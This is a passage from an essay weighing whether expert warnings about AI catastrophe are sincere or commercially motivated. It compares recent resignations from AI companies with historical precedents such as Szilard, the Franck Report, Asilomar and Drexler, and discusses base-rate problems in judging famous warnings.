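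Hedley was on one side of that quarrel and was recalling it years later. But if the account is roughly right, at least one of OpenAI's leaders saw worry about catastrophe as a distraction from raising money rather than a way to raise it. That is hard to reconcile with a company-wide plan to sell AI by frightening people. However, OpenAI had no product for the public in 2017, so its leaders may have realized only later that fear could be commercially useful.

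### What people gave up by leaving

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023. He had sold the company a start-up for $44 million ten years earlier and was already thinking of retiring, so he gave up little that he needed. He was also one of the most famous computer scientists. His departure is useful as evidence because it removed a motive, since he went on warning people after he had stopped working for a company that might profit from the warnings.

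In October 2023, Hinton wrote on X that Ng's theory made the danger of extinction sound like a conspiracy by large technology companies, and that his own departure from Google was a data point that didn't fit. His departure does refute the idea that everyone who gives such warnings is working for the industry, but not what Ng had said about the companies. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups in the American South who both wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted the customers, so neither group's motives could be inferred from the other's.

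Kokotajlo risked much more in 2024. OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $2 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the policy, OpenAI abandoned it and let him keep the shares. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is still strong evidence that he wanted to speak freely more than he wanted the money. He gained a reputation for integrity, which no doubt helped him raise funds for his non-profit and find readers, but those benefits were very uncertain when he put the $2 million at risk.

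Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic to leave, but according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. He would have owned them by about November, when Anthropic went public. Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions. Nobody has published the number of shares, but staying until the options vested would evidently have made him a good deal richer.

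Fortune (2026) concludes that nobody can accuse Coxon of hoping to make millions from Anthropic's success. That seems right, and it is the accusation most relevant to the theory that people warn of AI's dangers to advertise its power. He might have gained in other ways. His posts reached more than 100 million people, and Karpf expected him to have a well-paid job in AI safety within a week, though Coxon said he was leaving the industry. But he couldn't have expected such an audience, because similar posts had drawn far less attention. According to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million.

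These departures are not evidence of why people first gave warnings, and they do not clear the people who stayed of commercial motives. Hubinger said much the same as Coxon but stayed at Anthropic, probably partly because he thinks he can do more good there and partly because he likes the salary.

### Who gains from calm

Some critics of the warnings also have money at stake. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the attack on people like Coxon in September 2026. Accounts on X accused these people of running a paid campaign, sometimes on behalf of the AI companies, and concluded that AI was best left unregulated. Johnston is not neutral either, since he leads a group that campaigns against AI companies. He concedes that many well-funded organisations are spreading the message about risk and deserve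 scepticism too.

In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared people who warn about AI to the bootleggers and Baptists. His firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, which would be worth less under strict regulation. It was also the other main backer of the political group that Brockman supported. Andreessen's financial interest is as much a reason to doubt his reassurance as Amodei's is to doubt his warnings.

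Ng's company invests in AI start-ups, many of which can use free models, so he would lose from the restrictions that he attributes to his opponents' greed. But in 2009, when he was a professor at Stanford and had not yet worked for Google or Baidu, he sat on the AAAI panel that was sceptical about loss of control. He and Amodei each showed some sign of their later opinions before they had companies, which is about equally good evidence that commercial interest did not produce those opinions. The evidence is limited for both men. In Ng's case, the panel's report gives its members' collective view and not his own.

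Most of the critics on the left have no shares in AI companies to protect. Marx, Calo and Richard Seymour, who wrote the article in Jacobin, would gain nothing if AI companies rose in value. But they have readers who dislike large technology companies, and Calo works in a field that competes with AI safety for attention and grants. These interests are ordinary and about as strong as those of a writer on the other side. In September the news site Zeteo published Marx's essay alongside one by Soares, who argued that the danger was real, and invited readers to subscribe to read both.

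### Warnings that are sincere and still sell

Serazio's best point is that Coxon's warning could be "both alarmist and advertising". Denying that it was a stunt doesn't answer this point, because a sincere warning can sell a product as well as an insincere one. But by saying that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", Serazio gives up the claim about motive. He is left claiming that the warnings increase sales or investment, for which he gives a plausible argument but no measurements.

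Alexander's replies mostly don't address this weaker claim. Amodei's interest in the danger in 2013 does not show that talking about it in 2026 was bad for business. Alexander's third argument, that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb", is more relevant. Lawyers usually tell a company that is about to sell shares to say as little as possible in public, and it is hard to imagine them approving Hubinger's post. This is evidence against a deliberate plan, but an unplanned warning can still attract investors.

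Investors may also have selected worried founders, much as foundations may have selected worried researchers. Suppose ten people each want to start an AI company, and five of them are frightened of AI. If the frightened ones impress investors more, and investors fund four of them but only one of the others, four out of five heads of AI companies will be people who give warnings. Those four will be sincere and will have said the same things for years, but the critics would still be right that money explains why so many heads of AI companies give warnings. This is only a possibility, and testing it would require information about the founders who failed to raise money.

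People can easily take this suspicion too far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost anything an AI company says about its technology sounds suspicious. If a company says AI will soon be vastly more powerful, people ask why the company is racing to build it. If it said nothing about the danger and later had an accident, people would accuse it of a cover-up. Since companies attract suspicion whatever they say, the suspicion can't help us decide whether they are lying.

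Karpf is right that the insiders' sincerity doesn't make them credible, but how much this matters depends on the claim. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and he may well have picked it up from friends who think as he does. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is more credible. He runs that work, so he is in a good position to know, and he made the statement two months before the company asked the public to buy its shares.

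## What expert warnings in other fields show

Few of the private papers of people who warn about AI are public, and many of those came out through a lawsuit. Historians know much more about the physicists who feared nuclear weapons in the 1930s and 1940s, and about the biologists who in 1974 asked colleagues to stop some genetic experiments. In both cases they have found real fear of a disaster and also self-interest, but most of the self-interest appeared after the first warnings.

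### Szilard's secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had just fled Nazi Germany for England, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He thought an atom of some element might give off two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it. Those two would release four, and the four eight. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody then knew of an element that behaved this way.

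Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, because a chain reaction might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The next year he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed these events from Szilard's papers in *Scientists with a secret*.

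Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Weart thinks a patent was the only way a scientist could control how others used his work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard was trying to interest the British authorities and get them to pay for research. Grace found it unclear which of these he intended in her later study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). He may well have wanted money to pay for experiments. Wellerstein adds that many physicists of the time took out patents to put any profits back into science.

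When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he was living in New York with no job and no home. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, and in March he and his friends proposed a scheme to laboratories outside the dictatorships. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. He later proposed extra pay for young physicists who were not yet well known, since not publishing would hurt them more.

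Szilard evidently expected career interests to work against caution, and in Joliot's case they did. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. He and his colleagues also feared that rivals would overtake them and that they would then have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. They published in April 1939, estimating that each split atom released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the paper and alerted their governments.

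Szilard was trying to keep his warning from the public, so he can hardly have been seeking public fame with it. Persisting with such behaviour was also risky. In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, drafted an order to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but never sent it. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces the draft. Groves instead had agents follow Szilard, and wrote in 1945 that Szilard seemed loyal to no one but himself. The agents found nothing to support this. However, Szilard kept a well-paid job during the war, and he had so little respect for authority that he may have minded Groves's dislike less than most people would.

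Szilard's fear of atomic bombs also led him to help start work on them. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of such bombs, because they thought Germany might build one first. Altman made a similar argument about Google in 2015. The private papers show that Szilard's fear was real, though it probably had less effect than people commonly believe. Wellerstein thinks the Manhattan Project would have begun at about the same time without the letter, because its real impetus came from British scientists in 1941.

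### The Franck Report and the scientists' movement

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the bomb was nearly ready for use against Japan. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote a secret memorandum for the government. The memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), describes them as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" and says they felt it their duty to speak. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of many nations. They argued that if America instead used the bomb without warning, other countries would never trust an American proposal to ban it. They expected those countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later.

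The authors couldn't have been seeking public approval, since the public wasn't allowed to read the memorandum. But they were writing for wartime officials and chose arguments to suit them. They wrote that even if no treaty was possible, America should delay revealing the bomb so that it could build a larger stockpile before the arms race began. Because they wanted to prevent an arms race, this argument is better evidence of what they thought would persuade the War Department than of their own motives.

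A more revealing passage in the Franck Report describes living with a vision of Pearl Harbor repeated on a thousandfold scale in every major American city, so the scientists feared for their contemporaries. An army censor later inked out another sentence so thoroughly that historians could not read it for decades. In a 2014 update to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) wrote that he had found an original copy and made the sentence out. It expressed the fear that using the bomb early and unannounced might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", although he isn't certain of the word "nascent". Officials were unlikely to welcome the comparison, which makes it better evidence of what the scientists really thought.

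In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the memorandum, asked the army to declassify it. The officer who passed on his request believed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The scientists were also campaigning for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. By then the memorandum could help their reputation and their campaign, but these incentives had not applied in the same way when they wrote it.

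The campaign grew into a national movement, and *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) is its standard history. Scientists from the various laboratories formed a federation and told the public that America couldn't keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Wiener cited their example when he refused to share his military work.

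The scientists also had their own profession to defend. Under the May-Johnson bill, which the army favoured, people who broke its secrecy rules could face up to ten years in prison. According to the American Physical Society (APS), many physicists thought that the bill endangered their whole discipline. They argued against it, saying that secrecy would damage science and that the world needed international control of atomic weapons.

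One way to separate the two motives is to compare how hard the scientists worked for each aim. They helped to defeat the bill, and Congress created a civilian commission in 1946. They didn't get international control, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes this partly to their failure to fully support their own publicity campaign. These different results are weak evidence that the scientists cared more about their laboratories, because they could influence Congress much more easily than they could influence Stalin.

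### Asilomar and the fear of regulation

The biologists knew this history. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread among people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and gave up the experiment, as did Janet Mertz, the graduate student who would have based her thesis on it. Mertz later recalled thinking about the atomic bomb and not wanting to be responsible for even a tiny chance of killing a million people.

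These recollections come from *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), which quotes extensively from interviews and from Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy. No legislator was threatening to regulate the research when Berg and Mertz stopped, so a wish to avoid regulation can't easily explain their decision. Pollack admits that he could worry about the new techniques "without threatening my own career" because he worked close to them but didn't need them. He thinks that if he had been using them, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Berg likewise noticed that others readily saw risks in everybody's experiments except their own.

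By 1973 researchers could join DNA from almost any two organisms. After a conference that summer, its chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, sent and published a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger and recommend action if necessary. Baltimore (2022) recalls that the academy was slow to respond and that Paul Berg called a few people to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and everybody did.

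The committee spoke publicly about hazards, but David Baltimore later explained privately that it had also considered tactics. It made strong recommendations about two types of experiment but toned down its recommendation about a third, because the arguments about that type were harder to follow and a strong statement would have been harder to get accepted.

Self-interest is much more visible at the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, where scientists had to decide whether to end the pause. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to them if their experiments hurt somebody. Berg remembers that some scientists turned pale. The next day they agreed on safety rules, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a ban on the riskiest.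 A year later Singer wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation".

Krimsky thinks the organisers also managed the appearance of agreement. One working group wanted them to publish its findings in full, but they refused because the findings might look like a minority report. They kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore say scientists had no special competence in these matters, while Krimsky objects that leaving them out narrowed the policy. The historian Susan Wright goes further in *Molecular Politics* (1994), describing how scientists turned a broad social question into a technical one about containing bacteria, which they could answer themselves. The book's title echoes a remark from a closed meeting in 1976, where a participant admitted that concentrating on epidemics was more about politics than biology.

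None of this makes the original worry insincere, since the people who first raised it gave up experiments they wanted to do. But by 1975 the same people needed rules they could work under, and the obvious alternative was a law written by outsiders. Their wish to keep control explains the way they organised the meeting much better than it explains Pollack's telephone call.

The scientists' caution slowed their own research. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but then turned against it, and later complained that the rules had held up his laboratory's experiments for a couple of years. Berg says the caution won scientists public trust, and Congress never passed a law. He also gives a less flattering reason for the lack of a law. Some senators wanted to prohibit the research altogether, but they lost interest once Genentech and a few other companies began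 to make money from it. Commercial interests helped to end talk of danger in this case, whereas critics of AI companies assume that such interests encourage it.

The danger also turned out to be very small. Berg says most of the committee thought so at the time, but nobody could say the risk was zero.

### Drexler's promise

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, warned about a technology that he was also promoting and that didn't yet exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to cure ageing and open up space. But if one machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every machine kept copying itself at that rate, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Machines that escaped and lived off whatever they found might consume every living thing, a danger that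 became known as grey goo. Drexler also gave an early warning about AI in the same chapter, where he called thinking machines a basic threat to people.

Drexler had an obvious stake in being believed. The year the book came out, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), traces Drexler's ideas to the campaign for space colonies that he had joined as a student. Like Yudkowsky, Drexler seems to have started out hopeful about the technology he later warned about. Much less private material is available about him than about Szilard, so this account rests mainly on his publications and interviews.

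Sociologists have studied why people so often talk about a technology's promise and its dangers together. In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues reviewed the sociology of expectations, the study of how claims about the future affect the present. A researcher who promises a cure attracts money and colleagues before the cure exists, and then has to try to deliver it. A warning can have a similar effect, because it also assumes that the technology will work. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in 2007 about this assumption in ethical debates about nanotechnology, where people began by supposing that some machine might be possible and were soon discussing it as if it were on its way.

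Drexler's career suggests that such talk can harm the speaker. After Joy's 2000 article made grey goo famous, scientists seeking government money for nanotechnology kept their distance from Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible and in 2003 accused him of having "scared our children". The American government put billions of dollars into nanotechnology but very little into the kind that Drexler wanted. In 2004 Drexler said that he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo", and he and a colleague argued that molecular factories did not need parts that could get out of control. He may simply have found a safer design, but by then he also had a reason to play down the danger.

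### Communities, alarms and understatement

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of an epistemic community, which Ahmed and her colleagues later applied to AI safety. In an influential 1992 article, he argued that governments turn to such communities when they don't know what to do. He suggested telling them from interest groups by how they respond when new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes. An epistemic community should withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would look for other arguments.

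The biologists relaxed their rules as reassuring evidence came in, which seems to pass the test, but they had wanted looser rules all along, so an interest group would have done the same. The test is useful only when the evidence is unwelcome to the experts, for example if experiments showed that a danger was small and experts lost their grants for accepting this.

In France, Francis Chateauraynaud and Didier Torny studied alarms about asbestos, nuclear power and mad cow disease in *Les Sombres précurseurs* (1999). They popularised the term *lanceur d'alerte*, meaning someone who raises an alarm. Such a person points to signs that others can investigate, unlike a prophet of doom, who gives them nothing to check. If the alarm succeeds, officials, journalists and campaigners take it over for their own reasons, and the person who raised it loses control of it. Szilard told his colleagues exactly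 what to measure, the number of neutrons each atom released. Good and Vinge could offer nothing so definite, which may be one reason people took so long to take up their warnings.

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to understate future changes, whereas people who suspect experts of selfish motives usually expect them to exaggerate. Brysse and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several changes, including the rise in sea level. In 2007, for instance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left possible faster ice-sheet flow out of its projected range because scientists couldn't yet model it well. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms. Scientists value restraint, and they lose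 more respect for a dramatic prediction that turns out to be wrong than for one that was too cautious.

They don't claim that scientists underestimated everything, and projections of average temperature were fairly accurate. Their explanation also suits panels better than individuals, because a panel has to find words that all its members can accept. It might apply to the 2009 AAAI panel, but hardly to Yudkowsky, who wasn't accountable to any profession. In 1939 Fermi and Szilard disagreed about what caution required. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

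### Why famous cases can't give a base rate

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy collected cases in which experts gave correct warnings but were ignored, such as Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They also drew up criteria for recognising such warnings in future. The criteria cover the warning itself, the officials who should act on it, the critics and the person who gives it. That person typically has proven expertise, relies on data, feels personally responsible and is often hard to get on with. Clarke and Eddy then applied the criteria to people whose warnings are still untested, including Yudkowsky.

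Szilard would do very well on this list, but so would many people who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster and 20 of them are right. If 80% of those 20 have the traits on the list, and so do 40% of the other 980, then 16 experts who were right have the traits, as do 392 who were wrong. An expert with the traits therefore has only about a 4% chance of being right, compared with 2% for experts in general. Someone who studied only the successes would find the traits in 16 cases out of 20 and could overestimate how well they predict who is right.

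Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a visionary may be a crank who later turns out to be right. In 1934 Szilard had no experimental support for his chain reaction, and much of his patent was wrong. It relied on unstable particles, and he wanted to begin his search for a suitable element with iridium, which would not have worked. Popular histories leave this out, so he looks more obviously right than he did to the physicists who dismissed him.

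The same selection affects what historians can say about motives, because they study the archives of people whose warnings became important. If a chemist in 1950 made up a danger to get a grant and nobody believed it, probably nobody wrote a book about it. The sincerity of Szilard and Mertz therefore doesn't show that most people who raise alarms are sincere.

MIRI, a group worried about AI, commissioned Grace's two case studies because it had heard others cite Szilard and Asilomar as successes and wanted to know whether the stories were true and what they implied for AI. MIRI had an interest in finding that early action works, but the results were mixed. Szilard probably slowed the German nuclear project somewhat, though the project was so far behind that this may not have mattered. Asilomar improved laboratory safety but probably didn't prevent a disaster.

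Grace also found that Asilomar differs from early work on AI in ways that affect motive. Its leaders were among the most respected people in their field, and they worried about experiments they could do within weeks. Grace found no sign that they prepared for any danger more than fifteen years away. A biologist in 1974 could fear for people in the next laboratory and also had to worry about being sued. Neither concern applied to Good in 1965 or Yudkowsky in 2001. Szilard's case is closer to theirs, because he worked alone on an idea that most experts rejected. But he had a particular enemy in mind by 1939, and the bomb arrived only eleven years after his patent.

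There are few other cases to study. AI Impacts has looked for people who acted early against a new kind of risk, and Szilard's patent is one of its examples. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts only two occasions when scientists called for a halt to their own research until they could meet to discuss it, though there are several other contenders. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as an account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land rather than as a map.

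To estimate a base rate, a historian would have to choose the warnings before knowing how they turned out. The historian could collect every letter in *Science* and *Nature* between 1950 and 1980 in which a researcher warned of a serious danger from new technology, including the forgotten ones. They would then record what each writer stood to gain and whether the writer kept warning after the benefits stopped. Most of the writers would have left no surviving private papers, so the historian could learn more about their incentives than about their motives.
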